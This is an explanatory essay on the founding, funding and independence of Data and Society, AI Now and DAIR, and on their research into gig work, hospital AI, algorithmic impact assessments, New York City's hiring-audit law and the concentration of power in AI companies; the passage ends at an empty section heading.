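# Three independent AI ethics institutes: Data and Society, AI Now and DAIR

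## How the three institutes were founded and who pays for them

Data and Society, the AI Now Institute and the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) are US nonprofits that study how artificial intelligence affects people and who controls it. They are the best-known independent institutes in the AI ethics community, a loose network of computer scientists, social scientists, lawyers, journalists and activists. Most of its members work on present harms, the damage AI systems already do through discrimination, surveillance or bad working conditions. A separate community concentrates on existential risk, the risk that AI kills or permanently disempowers humanity.

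Researchers in AI ethics usually describe AI systems as sociotechnical, meaning their effects depend on the people, rules and workplaces around them as well as on their code. For example, a program that scores welfare claims may do much less damage in an office where a caseworker reviews every score than in one where nobody does.

The community's main meeting is the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency, or FAccT (the ACM is a professional society for computer scientists). It began in 2014 as a workshop at a machine learning conference, became a separate conference in 2018 and met in Montréal in June 2026. *Taking Stock at FAccT* (Dudy, Simson and Long, 2026) describes how its scope grew from fairness in machine learning models to law, policy and philosophy. The organisers want more than technical fixes for bias, and also ask whether institutions should hand certain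 decisions to software at all (Brown University's Data Science Institute, 2025).

All three institutes believe that AI already harms people who have had little say in how companies and governments use it, and that researchers paid by AI companies cannot study those harms freely. A dispute at the FAccT conference illustrates the second belief. In 2021 the conference published an algorithm audit (a test of an automated system for bias or other faults) of hiring software made by the company Pymetrics. Pymetrics paid the university team, set the criteria for the test and supplied four of the paper's eight authors, including its chief executive. It also gave the team source code that outsiders normally never see. In *Confronting Power and Corporate Capture at the FAccT Conference*, Young, Katell and Krafft (2022) treat the paper as an example of corporate capture, which is companies' influence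 over the research or researchers meant to examine them. The auditors could hardly have done the work without the company, but the company decided what they would look at.

### Three foundings

The social scientist danah boyd, who writes her name without capitals, founded Data and Society in New York in 2013. She had worked at Microsoft Research since 2009, and Microsoft provided the starting money. The institute did not really open until 2014. Boing Boing shared its call for a first group of fellows in December 2013, in *NYC think-tank devoted to critical analysis of Big Data seeks fellows*, and the institute named them in August 2014. The tax filings that ProPublica collects under *Data & Society Research Institute* are consistent with this, showing that the institute took in $1.37 million but spent only $211,000 in the year to May 2014.

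AI Now grew out of a 2016 symposium that the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy organised under President Obama. Meredith Whittaker and Kate Crawford, a principal researcher at Microsoft Research, led the event, which dealt with the near-term effects of AI on inequality, work, health care and ethics. They launched the institute at New York University in November 2017. Crawford objected that people treated the use of AI in hospitals, schools and courts as a purely technical problem, when it also needed sociologists, lawyers and historians. AI Now has been independent since mid-2022, after its leaders had begun advising the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection and competition agency. Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West now direct it, and Whittaker is its chief advisor.

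DAIR began with a dispute between Timnit Gebru and Google's leadership over a paper she had co-written on the dangers of large language models, AI systems trained on very large amounts of text to predict and produce language. Gebru co-led Google's Ethical AI team. On 2 December 2020, she wrote on Twitter that the company had "immediately fired" her. Google said she had resigned. Jeff Dean, then the head of its AI research, told staff that the paper fell short of the company's standard for publication, that Gebru had named conditions for staying, and that Google had accepted her decision to leave. In the following months, Google dismissed Margaret Mitchell, the team's other leader. Tech Brew notes in *Timnit Gebru debuts DAIR, an AI ethics group* that the company disputes Mitchell's account as well.

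Gebru opened DAIR exactly a year after the tweet. In the announcement, *Timnit Gebru Launches Independent AI Research Institute* (2021), she said AI "needs to be brought back down to earth." She promised research rooted in the communities AI affects, done by people who would not have to move to Silicon Valley.

### Where the money comes from

Data and Society lists Microsoft as its only funder for 2013. Foundations began funding it in 2014. That year MacArthur, a large private foundation in Chicago, granted $875,000 for work on privacy and trust in online learning and $400,000 to study "intelligent systems", software that takes over judgments from human managers. One of MacArthur's programmes had already paid for boyd's doctoral research, Inside Philanthropy reported in *A New Think Tank on Data and Society*. Microsoft made its last grant in 2017.

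In January 2020 the institute adopted a gift acceptance policy, which it explains in its *Statement on Organizational Independence and Gift Acceptance*. Staff review each potential donor's ethics, the other groups it supports and the conditions it attaches. They refuse gifts from donors who will not identify themselves to the institute, and gifts that might create an appearance of influence. The published criteria contain no general ban on corporate money, and the institute has received some indirectly. Its funder list for 2018 includes the Partnership on AI, which Microsoft, Google, Facebook, IBM and Amazon founded. The 2024 list includes the Notre Dame-IBM Tech Ethics Lab.

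In the year to May 2025, Data and Society took in $6.61 million, 99 per cent of it from contributions, and spent $6.67 million. Its net assets of about $10 million would cover a year and a half of spending at that rate, which gives it some room to turn a donor down. The MacArthur Foundation lists fourteen grants to the institute between 2014 and 2024, worth $4.76 million in all, or about 8 per cent of everything Data and Society had taken in by May 2025.

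AI Now's early finances are less clear. Rodrigo Ochigame, a former researcher at the MIT Media Lab, reported in The Intercept's *The Invention of “Ethical AI”* (2019) that Microsoft, Google and Google's subsidiary DeepMind had partly funded it. AI Now doesn't name these companies in its current funding statement, but it promises there that no funder or affiliated institution, "past or present, corporate, foundation-based, or educational", dictates its findings, which suggests that some of them were corporate. It has taken no money from corporate donors since mid-2022.

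AI Now's present size is also hard to judge. According to *Ai Now Institute Inc*, a page on the nonprofit records website Holdings, AI Now has had its own tax exemption only since June 2025, and the site shows no annual tax return for it. Its grants give some idea of its size. The Ford Foundation gave $367,500 for the year from November 2025, and in February 2026 the MacArthur Foundation announced $2 million to expand AI Now's work on national security.

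DAIR started with $3.7 million from foundations. Its first donors included the Ford and MacArthur foundations, the Kapor Center and the Open Society Foundations, and the Rockefeller Foundation announced nearly $200,000 more in March 2022. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation approved another $1.1 million, which it paid through a different nonprofit, Code for Science and Society. In 2025 the Ford Foundation gave $1.25 million and the MacArthur Foundation $800,000, both as general support that DAIR may spend as it sees fit. Spread over their terms, the two 2025 grants come to a little over $1.1 million a year, roughly a sixth of Data and Society's income. Gebru also planned from the start to earn money by consulting on AI ethics so that DAIR would depend less on donors, though clients can leave too.

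| | Data and Society | AI Now | DAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders | danah boyd | Kate Crawford, Meredith Whittaker | Timnit Gebru |
| Date | 2013, first fellows in 2014 | November 2017 | 2 December 2021 |
| Leaders, with date of record | Janet Haven (year to May 2025) | Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West (November 2026) | Timnit Gebru (at the launch, 2021) |
| Funders | Microsoft until 2017; foundations; the National Science Foundation | Reportedly Microsoft, Google and DeepMind at first; now foundations | Foundations |
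| Corporate money | Case by case, under the 2020 policy | None since mid-2022 | Aims to be free of Big Tech's influence; planned to earn consulting fees |

### How independent are they?

Ochigame's essay went beyond AI Now's funding and accused technology companies of promoting "ethical AI" because it turned attention to voluntary principles and tests for bias. A government can leave a technology unregulated, require technical adjustments that cost the makers little, or restrict or ban the technology. Ochigame argued that the companies oppose only the last of these. In 2019 San Francisco and three other cities passed strict bans on facial recognition, while Microsoft lobbied in Washington state for a milder law that would require measures such as bias tests. Ochigame added that big firms may even prefer such a law to no law, because they can afford the staff to comply with it. This is usually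 called regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules meant to restrain it to its own advantage.

Ochigame had seen some of this firsthand. In 2018 the Partnership on AI drafted advice on a California bill that would expand the use of software to score defendants before trial. Ochigame and several Media Lab colleagues had concluded from their own research that courts should not use such scores. The Partnership's statement focused on minimum requirements for using them responsibly. Joichi Ito, the lab's director, complained privately that the Partnership watered down objections.

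The essay gives strong evidence about the Media Lab and the Partnership, but little about Data and Society and AI Now. Ochigame lists these two among institutes that took industry money and mentions their founders' jobs at Microsoft, but gives no instance of a company altering or blocking their research. The description of Data and Society as "directed by a Microsoft researcher" is also imprecise, because Janet Haven had been executive director since at least the year ending May 2018 and boyd was the unpaid president of the board. Still, boyd kept the presidency until August 2022 and a board seat until March 2023 and worked for Microsoft the whole time, so the institute's tie to the company lasted more than five years after the grants ended.

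*The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) covers funding in the wider field and compares technology companies' gifts to universities with the tobacco industry's. Abdalla and Abdalla searched the public CVs of computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto for funding from any of fourteen companies. They could establish the research funding of 33 of the 49 professors who had published on AI ethics since 2015. Of those 33, 19 (58 per cent) had at some point won a grant or award from one of the companies. The number rose to 32 when past jobs and student funding were included.

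These numbers support weaker conclusions than people sometimes draw from them. The funding of sixteen professors remained unknown, and a single award many years ago counted the same as a current grant. More important, *The Grey Hoodie Project* also covers everyone at the four universities who worked on AI, and the share of those with known funding who had taken company money was also 58 per cent (48 of 83). Ethics researchers were therefore as likely as other AI researchers to have taken company money, which is what one would see if the companies simply funded AI departments. Abdalla and Abdalla argue that a scholar who needs grants will drift toward questions the donor likes, whatever the donor intends. They do not claim that the companies meant to influence anyone.

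FAccT has the same problem. Google sponsored it in each of its first three years, and Microsoft and Facebook did in two of them. *Four Years of FAccT* (Laufer et al., 2022) surveyed authors, reviewers and organisers and found that industry influence was one of their main worries. One respondent said that some questions "are difficult to ask within industrial research". Money may also affect which work gets noticed. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) found that industry pays for a growing number of AI papers, and that these increasingly cite one another.

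Disclosure is the mildest remedy for funders' influence, but it is unreliable when people disagree about what to disclose. According to *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025), scientists differ on whether past funding or special access to company data counts as a competing interest. Abdalla and Abdalla prefer what medical ethicists call sequestration, cutting the financial tie or at least severely limiting it. AI Now has done that since 2022. Data and Society instead screens its donors and publishes its funders, tax returns and audited accounts.

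Both institutes reject the suggestion that donors steer them. Data and Society says in *Our Supporters* that it accepts no funding that would interfere with its work. AI Now says its grants generally support broad goals and give funders no say over results, and it cites its publications as proof. That is a reasonable answer about findings but a weaker one about the choice of subject, because MacArthur's $2 million is specifically for work on national security. Money set aside for one topic will lead an institute to do more work on it.

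Gebru has been franker about foundations than either. In an essay for The Guardian, written when DAIR opened, she argued that the technology leaders who push out people like her also control big philanthropy and the government's agenda for AI research. If she antagonised a possible funder, she wrote, "it is not only my job on the line" but her colleagues' jobs too. She proposed dedicated government funding for independent AI research. Data and Society has had some public money, from the National Science Foundation, but all three institutes rely mainly on foundations.

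Some of that foundation money does come from technology fortunes. Data and Society paid for part of its early AI research with a grant from the Ethics and Governance of AI Fund, the $27 million fund that Ito helped to run and that Ochigame attacked. According to Ochigame, most of the fund's money came from Pierre Omidyar, the founder of eBay, and Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn who sat on Microsoft's board. Ochigame's essay acknowledged that Omidyar also financed The Intercept, which published it.

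The funding has since become more concentrated. In October 2025 the MacArthur Foundation and nine others launched Humanity AI, a coalition that plans to spend $500 million over five years on giving the public more say over AI. Its members include Ford, Omidyar's philanthropic organisation, the Mozilla Foundation and the Packard Foundation, whose money came from Hewlett-Packard. Seven of the ten had already funded Data and Society. In 2026 the Ford Foundation announced the first grants from the coalition's shared fund in *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants*. They included $500,000 each for AI Now and DAIR, and $3 million for AI Civics, a project on public participation that Data and Society leads. These three grants make up half of the first $8 million. The Partnership on AI received $500,000 in the same round.

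The foundations also share people with the institutes. John Palfrey, MacArthur's president since 2019, was earlier the secretary of Data and Society's board. None of this is evidence that a foundation has changed a finding, and foundations, unlike Microsoft or Google, do not sell the systems that the institutes study. The clearer risk is that the institutes could all lose funding at once. Ford's latest grants to DAIR and AI Now, for example, were due to end one month apart, in September and October 2026.

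## Data and Society's studies of automated systems in use

Data and Society's researchers believe that understanding what an automated system does requires watching it at work among the people who use it or are subject to it, not just examining its code and accuracy scores. The institute says its research reveals the values and decisions behind these systems so that societies can govern them better. In a policy brief, *AI Governance Needs Sociotechnical Expertise*, it asks governments to involve social scientists and humanities scholars in regulating AI.

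The institute has also offered fellowships since 2014 to people from universities, journalism, law and engineering, and it holds seminars where researchers discuss unfinished papers. Janet Haven, its executive director, served from 2022 to 2025 on the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee, which could only advise the US executive branch, and chaired its working group on rights, trust and safety. Her seat shows that the institute had access to government, but not that it influenced policy. Data and Society says Haven also sits on a steering committee at the Partnership on AI, the company-founded group that Ochigame criticised.

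### Uber drivers and hospital nurses

Uber told its drivers that they would be their own bosses. Rosenblat and Stark (2016), in *Algorithmic Labor and Information Asymmetries*, compared that promise with what drivers experienced. From December 2014 to September 2015 they followed five online forums where drivers swapped advice and complaints. They collected about 1,350 items and interviewed seven drivers at length. A grant from Microsoft Research paid for part of the work.

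They found that the app did much of a manager's work. A driver had about 15 seconds to accept a ride, without seeing the destination or the fare, and risked suspension for cancelling unprofitable trips. In Savannah, Georgia, the minimum fare was $5. Uber took a $1 fee and then at least 20 per cent of the rest, leaving the driver at most $3.20 for fuel, other costs and pay. Passengers acted as supervisors by rating each trip, and drivers generally needed an average of about 4.6 out of 5 to stay on the app.

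Uber also raised fares where demand was high and showed drivers these areas on a map. But the higher fare depended on the passenger's location, so a driver who went to an area paying 3.5 times the normal fare might get a request from a neighboring area at 1.5 times. Sometimes so many drivers arrived that the increase disappeared. Uber's messages described predicted demand in much the same words as measured demand. When one driver complained that a supposedly record night was dead, support staff replied that predictions based on past years would never be fully accurate.

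Rosenblat and Stark acknowledge that drivers who post on forums may be unhappier than other drivers. Seven interviews are also too few to establish how common a complaint is. In a 2015 survey that Uber commissioned, 85 per cent of drivers called flexibility a major reason for driving. Hiding the destination from drivers can also prevent them from refusing trips to certain neighbourhoods. The study is stronger evidence about the app's rules, which could affect any driver, than about how much those rules harm drivers on average.

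The institute's best-known hospital study, *Repairing Innovation* (Elish and Watkins, 2020), is about the workers who made a system called Sepsis Watch succeed. Duke University and its hospital system developed Sepsis Watch, which uses machine learning to estimate a patient's risk of sepsis, a deadly complication of infection that doctors can treat but often struggle to diagnose. The research, on the system's introduction in the emergency department, took two years, according to PS News (2023). An earlier paper on the project (Elish, 2018) drew on about 20 hours of interviews with clinicians, technologists and administrators and about 15 hours of observation on the wards.

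Specialist nurses had to pass the system's warnings on to doctors, who were used to giving nurses instructions. Some doctors ignored the warnings or asked why the software had flagged a patient. "I wouldn't have a good answer because it's based on an algorithm," the nurse practitioner Dina Sarro said in *AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It*. The nurses used what they knew about the doctors' schedules and habits to work out how to raise a risk score tactfully. Elish and Watkins call this repair work, because the new tool had disrupted the hospital's usual working relationships and the nurses mended them. They argue that such work is essential to AI but that few people notice or value it.

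A hospital could therefore buy the same software, give its nurses no time for this work and get much worse results. But interviews and observation cannot show whether Sepsis Watch saved lives, and Duke may not be typical. Sendak et al., who developed the system, describe successful uses of machine learning in routine care as exceedingly rare.

Data and Society also became known in the late 2010s for research on disinformation. In *Alternative Influence* (2018), Rebecca Lewis mapped about 65 political commentators on YouTube, from mainstream conservatives to white nationalists, by recording who appeared on whose shows. Lewis argued that these appearances could lead viewers toward more extreme views. The main objections to the method are that a guest may have come to argue with the host, and that a map of guests doesn't show what viewers watched next or came to believe.

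### Algorithmic impact assessments

Field studies usually come after a system has begun to affect people. An algorithmic impact assessment, a documented review of whom a system may harm, is supposed to happen before then and give outsiders a chance to object. AI Now proposed these assessments for public agencies in April 2018. In *Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, Reisman, Schultz and colleagues (2018) modelled them partly on the environmental impact statements that US federal agencies have to prepare.

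Suppose a city's child-welfare agency wants to buy software that scores each report of neglect by how much danger the child seems to be in. Under AI Now's proposal, the agency would go through these steps:

1. It publishes its definition of an "automated decision system". The definition should cover the risk score, the records behind it and the way caseworkers use it, but leave out the office spell-checker.
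2. It announces that it plans to use the score, for what purpose, on which families, under what rules and from what date.
3. It assesses the score for errors and bias and explains what it will do about them. For example, it might ask whether poor families get higher scores simply because they use more public services and so appear in more records.
4. It sets out how independent researchers will be able to examine the score once caseworkers are using it. The contract should make the vendor give up trade secrecy over test results and other information that outsiders need.
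5. It invites comments from the public and answers open questions.
6. If it has overlooked a serious problem, families can complain to an oversight body and then go to court, and they may be able to stop the agency from using the score.
7. It repeats the assessment regularly, perhaps every two years.

The agency would have to finish its disclosures before deciding to use the software. The same rules would apply to software that a city gets for free. Palantir, a data analysis company, gave its platform to the New Orleans police at no charge, which made the arrangement less visible to the city council. After a journalist revealed the arrangement, the mayor's office let the agreement expire.

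The proposal still leaves the first judgment to an agency that may already want the software. Data and Society's report *Assembling Accountability* (Moss, Watkins and colleagues, 2021) deals with this problem at length. It uses the sociologist Mark Bovens's definition of accountability, in which an actor, such as a company or agency, must explain its conduct to a forum that can question it, judge it and impose consequences. By this definition, a company that voluntarily audits itself is not accountable to anyone, however careful the audit.

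Moss and colleagues compared five older kinds of assessment, which cover the environment, city budgets, human rights, data protection and privacy. They identified ten parts that all of them share. For the child-welfare score, the ten parts might look like this:

| Part of the assessment | Child-welfare example |
|---|---|
| Source of legitimacy | A city law requires the assessment |
| Actor and forum | The agency answers to the city council, which can block the purchase |
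| Catalysing event | The agency proposes to buy the software |
| Time frame | Before the contract, then every two years |
| Public access | The city publishes the report and a plain summary |
| Public consultation | Parents, caseworkers and family lawyers give evidence |
| Method | Tests on past cases and interviews with families |
| Assessors | Experts independent of the agency and the council |
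| Impacts | Measured effects, such as different error rates for different groups |
| Harms and redress | Families can appeal and have false records corrected |

Environmental assessments show how the parts fit together. In 2014 the oil company Anadarko wanted to drill dozens of gas wells on federal land in Wyoming. It had to hire consultants to study the effects on soil, water, wildlife and historic remains, then submit their report to the Bureau of Land Management, which could refuse a permit. The bureau published the report and took comments before it approved the wells. By contrast, no existing algorithmic assessment dealt adequately with all ten parts, according to *Assembling Accountability*.

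Assessors can measure a system's impacts and still miss its harms. Even if the vendor removed every difference in error rates from the child-welfare score, the score could work exactly as its designers intended and still harm families by keeping them under constant watch.

Moss and colleagues do not recommend a single arrangement of the ten parts because they think the people affected should help decide it. This is reasonable, since a hospital and a police force need different rules, but it gives legislators no model law to copy and gives companies room to argue for a weak version. Selbst, in *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, expects the profit motive and the fear of lawsuits to discourage companies from considering harms early. Selbst still thinks the paperwork could help regulators write better rules later, even if compliance is incomplete.

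### New York City's hiring law

New York City has tried a narrower procedure in Local Law 144, which has been in force since July 2023 and covers software that helps employers choose whom to hire or promote. Employers that use it must hire an independent auditor every year, post a summary of the results online and tell candidates about the software, as the law firm DLA Piper explains in *Critical audit of NYC AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

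The audit compares how often the software selects people of different sexes and races. If it advances 40 per cent of men and 30 per cent of women, the women's "impact ratio" is 30 divided by 40, or 0.75. US regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a reason to look for discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer may publish a low ratio and keep using the software.

Researchers from Cornell University, Data and Society and the nonprofit Consumer Reports tested compliance in late 2023. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched the websites and job pages of 391 employers as if they were looking for work, spending up to 30 minutes on each. After checking what the students found and asking employers to correct mistakes, the researchers had 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in the city at the time,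 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice.

These numbers do not prove that the other employers broke the law. The law applies only if the software's score is the sole basis for a decision, outweighs every other factor or overrules a conclusion reached in another way. Two employers could therefore use identical software and only one would need an audit, and each employer decides for itself whether the law applies. An employer with no audit online might use no such software, believe it is exempt, still be looking for an auditor or be hiding a bad result. It might also email its notices to candidates, where the students could not see them. The researchers call this situation "null compliance" because an outsider cannot tell a breach from an exemption. Of the 26 employers that answered their questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

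The published audits are also suspiciously good. Only nine of their 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, while auditors told researchers in a companion study that many hiring tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that level. Some auditors' clients paid for an audit and then decided not to post it. They have an obvious incentive to withhold a bad ratio, because anyone who wants to sue could use it as evidence. A discrimination case can cost much more than the largest fine for a single continuing violation, which is about $547,500 a year.

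The sample came mostly from employers that recruit Cornell students, so it is weak evidence about shops or warehouses. But later evidence supports the same conclusion. Gerchick et al. (2025) searched for every audit that employers and vendors had made public by early November 2024 and found only 44 reports.

*Null Compliance* recommends that the law cover any tool that scores or ranks applicants, however an employer says it uses the results, and that employers file their audits in one public register. AI Now's 2018 proposal offered part of a solution by requiring an agency to publish its definition of an automated system, even if the agency thought it had no such systems, so that the public could dispute the definition. New York's law gives job seekers no similar opportunity.

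The law has still had some effect. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported that some employers stopped using hiring software in New York even though nobody was enforcing the law. *Null Compliance* suggests that the law's most likely benefit may be making employers stop and think. Whether dropping the software reduces discrimination is unknown, because human recruiters can be biased too.

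Enforcement was weak for at least the first two years. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied on complaints, and job seekers who don't know that software has screened them are unlikely to complain. In December 2025 the state comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit of the department's enforcement. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one possible violation. DiNapoli's staff reviewed the same companies and found 17, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The department has since promised to look for violations itself.

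It is now better equipped to do so. The law firm WilmerHale reports in *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) that Sam Levine, formerly of the Federal Trade Commission, became commissioner early in 2026, and that the department has gained money and staff and become more aggressive. These changes affect the department's work generally and aren't yet evidence that more employers obey the hiring law. The city is still gathering basic facts, and New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study of how hiring software and other algorithmic tools affect employees.

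### Red-teaming and public participation

An impact ratio suits software that ranks job applicants, but it is little use for a chatbot, which can go wrong in many different ways. Developers often test chatbots by red-teaming, an organised attempt to make a system fail. Data and Society studied the practice in *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025), written with the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, a nonprofit that collects information about AI failures. The researchers interviewed red-teamers and attended public red-teaming events. They consider red-teaming useful for finding failures but think it has to be combined with other kinds of evaluation. They also ask who chooses the failures to look for, and whether anyone has to fix what the testers find.

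A major project of 2026, AI Civics, takes up the related question of how the public can take part in decisions about AI.

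## AI Now's case for limiting the power of AI companies

In its first years, AI Now mostly asked agencies and companies to test their AI systems better. It now argues that better tests will achieve little while a few companies control the technology, and it campaigns for antitrust action, bans and limits on new data centers.

### From black boxes to bans

AI Now Institute (2017) announced its second annual report on 18 October 2017, shortly before the institute's formal launch. The report recommended that core public agencies, such as those in criminal justice, welfare and education, stop using "black box" systems, whose workings the public cannot examine. Teachers in Texas had successfully sued a school district that evaluated them with such an algorithm.

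AI Now's demand that core public agencies stop using "black box" algorithms was milder than it sounds, because the main condition was that agencies open their systems to public auditing, testing and review. *Let’s begin by removing ‘black box’ algorithms from core public agencies*, the institute's post introducing the report, compared AI systems with new drugs, which go through trials before release and monitoring afterwards. AI Now wanted AI companies to lead the testing. The post described the problem as a lack of standards for using AI safely and fairly, "not the willful misuse of AI".

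AI Now soon became less patient with companies. Its *AI Now Report 2018* concluded that internal governance at most of them was failing to hold anyone accountable for AI systems, and proposed putting ordinary employees on their boards. The institute also wanted the agencies that already oversee fields such as health and education to get new powers over AI in those fields.

*AI Now 2019 Report*, by Crawford, Dobbe and colleagues (2019), went further and praised the tenants, students and technology workers who were trying to stop some uses of AI altogether. Its first recommendation was that regulators ban affect recognition, software that claims to infer emotions or character from faces, voices or bodies, in important decisions about people's lives. The AI Now Institute's examples were hiring, insurance pricing, assessing patients' pain and judging students' performance. Its objection was that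 the science behind the software is in dispute. A person may scowl from anger, concentration or a headache, for example. Opening the software to inspection would not have met this objection.

The companies the institute criticised included HireVue, which scored job applicants' video interviews. Its spokeswoman replied that the technology had helped candidates by removing "very significant human bias" (Biometric Update, *AI Now calls for ban on affect recognition*). The bias of human interviewers does not make a face a good guide to someone's work. In January 2021 HireVue announced that it had stopped analysing applicants' faces. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, had filed a complaint about the company with the Federal Trade Commission, so AI Now was at most one source of the pressure.

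The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, contains a similar but narrower ban. Since February 2025, it has barred employers and schools from using AI to infer people's emotions from their faces, voices or other biometric data, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban also applies to recruitment under the European Commission's guidance, so it covers AI Now's examples of hiring and schools. The act lets insurers use emotion recognition under stricter rules, and does not count pain as an emotion.

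The act's preamble also cites doubts about the science. But the Commission's first draft, in 2021, had no such ban. The European Parliament added one after the EU's own data protection authorities and many campaign groups asked for it. AI Now made the argument before most of them, but this doesn't show that it persuaded the legislators.

### Police records and New York's task force

Predictive policing software uses past records to forecast where crimes will happen or who will be involved. Suppose two districts have the same amount of crime but the police patrol one twice as heavily. Officers will record more offences there, the software will rate it as more dangerous, and the police will send even more officers.

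In *Dirty Data, Bad Predictions* (2019), Richardson, Schultz and Crawford studied 13 US jurisdictions where police records were likely to be especially bad. Each had used or developed predictive software while under investigation or court-monitored agreements over corrupt, racially biased or otherwise illegal policing. In nine of the 13, records from the period of misconduct were available to the software. The clearest case was Chicago, where tainted records went directly into the city's system. The researchers judged the risk extremely high in New Orleans. In Maricopa County, Arizona, the authorities had disclosed too little for them to assess the risk properly.

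The study shows that the software could have learned from bad records, but secrecy prevented the researchers from measuring how much this distorted its forecasts. They also chose the 13 jurisdictions because of police misconduct there, so the results cannot show how common the problem is among American police forces.

Jeffrey Brantingham, an anthropologist who helped found the predictive policing company PredPol, thinks researchers should find and correct the biases in police data instead of rejecting it. In a randomised trial in Los Angeles, Brantingham and two colleagues found no significant difference in the racial make-up of arrests between days when officers followed the software and days when they followed human analysts. That is useful evidence that the software did not make racial disparities in arrests worse, though the analysts may have had the same biases. Richardson and colleagues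 doubt that anyone can clean the worst records, because police may have planted the evidence in one case, talked the victim out of reporting another and misclassified a third.

Los Angeles police decided in 2019 to drop some of their crime data programs. AI Now's *LAPD to scrap some crime data programs after criticism* reproduces press coverage that cites the study and quotes Richardson. But the department's inspector general had also criticised the programs, and local activists had campaigned against them for years.

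AI Now was more directly involved in New York City's attempt to regulate its own algorithms. When the institute published its 2017 report, the city council was considering a bill that would have made agencies publish the source code of systems they used to make decisions. The council instead passed a law that created a task force to recommend rules. Meredith Whittaker sat on the task force, but the city never gave its members a list of the systems that agencies used. The task force's final report, published in November 2019, consisted mostly of general principles.

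The next month AI Now published *Confronting Black Boxes*, a shadow report edited by Rashida Richardson. It described how the task force had failed and collected recommendations from outside researchers and advocates. The episode suggests that a body with no power to demand information cannot oversee much. A 2022 city law requires agencies to report their algorithmic tools every year. It gives the public some of the disclosure in AI Now's proposal for algorithmic impact assessments, but not the chance to object before an agency starts using a tool.

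### The argument from concentrated power

Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West set out the institute's newer position in *Confronting Tech Power* (2023). Brennan, Kak and Myers West (2025), in *Artificial Power*, developed it with comments from Janet Haven of Data and Society and Timnit Gebru of DAIR, among many others. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Advanced AI requires enormous computing power, a lot of data and a way to reach customers.
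2. A few companies control all of these, so newcomers have to depend on them.
3. Those companies can absorb audits and voluntary rules without changing how they make money.
4. Governments should therefore use competition law, ban some uses of AI outright and give the public control over whether companies may build data centers.

Brennan and colleagues argue that the important question is whether the unaccountable power of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, is good for society, rather than whether ChatGPT is useful.

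There is good evidence that newcomers depend on the largest technology companies. *Artificial Power* lists OpenAI, which Microsoft backed, and Anthropic, which Amazon and Google backed, among the main AI developers. A Federal Trade Commission staff report in January 2025 found that such deals required the developers to spend much of the money on their investors' cloud services. When the US Justice Department asked a court to make Google sell its Chrome browser, OpenAI offered to buy it, which suggests that even a very well-funded company badly wanted a way to reach users.

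Chinese open-weight models are the main difficulty for this part of the argument. Their developers publish the trained model, so anyone with suitable hardware can run it. DeepSeek, which grew out of a hedge fund, released a model in January 2025 that came close to OpenAI's best at the time. By late 2026 the strongest open-weight models were Chinese and only some months behind the leading American ones. A hospital could run one on its own machines without buying anything from Microsoft or Google. *The Data Center Storm* (Finn, 2026), AI Now's slides for local organisers, therefore goes too far with its slogan "There is no AI without Big Tech".

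AI Now's leaders answered a version of this objection in *Nature* in 2024, when David Widder, Whittaker and Myers West argued that publishing a model does not give anyone the computing power to train a rival or serve millions of users. Their reply is reasonable, since DeepSeek trained its model on Nvidia chips, and some of the best Chinese models come from Alibaba, itself a giant cloud company. I don't expect open models to end the concentration of computing power, but they have loosened the companies' control over the models themselves.

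The claim that companies can absorb audits without changing much fits what happened under New York City's hiring law, where few employers posted one. But audits sometimes work. Public tests of commercial face recognition led several companies to reduce their error rates. AI Now answers that accurate face recognition can still be used to watch people who have done nothing wrong. *Confronting Tech Power* adds that audits leave much of the work to outsiders who have the least money and access. Both points are fair, but most of the evidence concerns weak or voluntary audits. Companies would find it much harder to absorb a compulsory audit with a minimum standard and large fines.

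*Artificial Power* also made claims about the technology and the business that have aged badly. It called AI a bubble, said that "no profit-making use cases exist yet, or are even on the horizon", and emphasised research in which AI systems failed at basic tasks. OpenAI and Anthropic have since increased their sales many times over, though OpenAI was still making large losses in late 2026, and AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day. The argument about power does not depend on these claims. Brennan and colleagues wrote that their concerns apply whether or not AI works well, and more capable AI presumably gives its owners more power.

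Competition law has so far achieved less than AI Now hoped. *Artificial Power* counted the government's cases against Google and Meta among "major legal wins". In September 2025 a federal judge declined to make Google sell Chrome, partly because AI chatbots had brought new competition to online search. Two months later another judge ruled that Meta did not hold an illegal monopoly.

The case against limiting data centers is that it would delay AI's benefits. In the Center for Data Innovation's *Congress Has Two Very Different Bipartisan Paths on AI*, Daniel Castro argues that moratoriums, development pauses and sweeping regulation would together hold back American companies and economic growth. He wants the government to speed up the use of AI in health care, education and transport, where it could improve services and cut costs. The center belongs to a think tank that takes money from technology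 companies, but readers should still judge the argument on its merits.

AI Now answers that companies overstate these benefits and keep most of the gains, while workers get closer surveillance and less secure jobs. It also thinks the industry uses the race with China to escape regulation. AI Now argues more convincingly about who gains from AI than about how much there is to gain. If AI does speed up medical research, a delay would harm patients, and AI Now says little about how to weigh that harm.

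The institute's remedies are also in some tension with each other. A limit on new data centers could protect the companies that already own the most computing power, which is the opposite of what competition law is for. AI Now can reply that it does not want more firms competing to build ever larger models, since *Artificial Power* rejects the industry's whole push toward large-scale AI.

### Advising regulators and legislators

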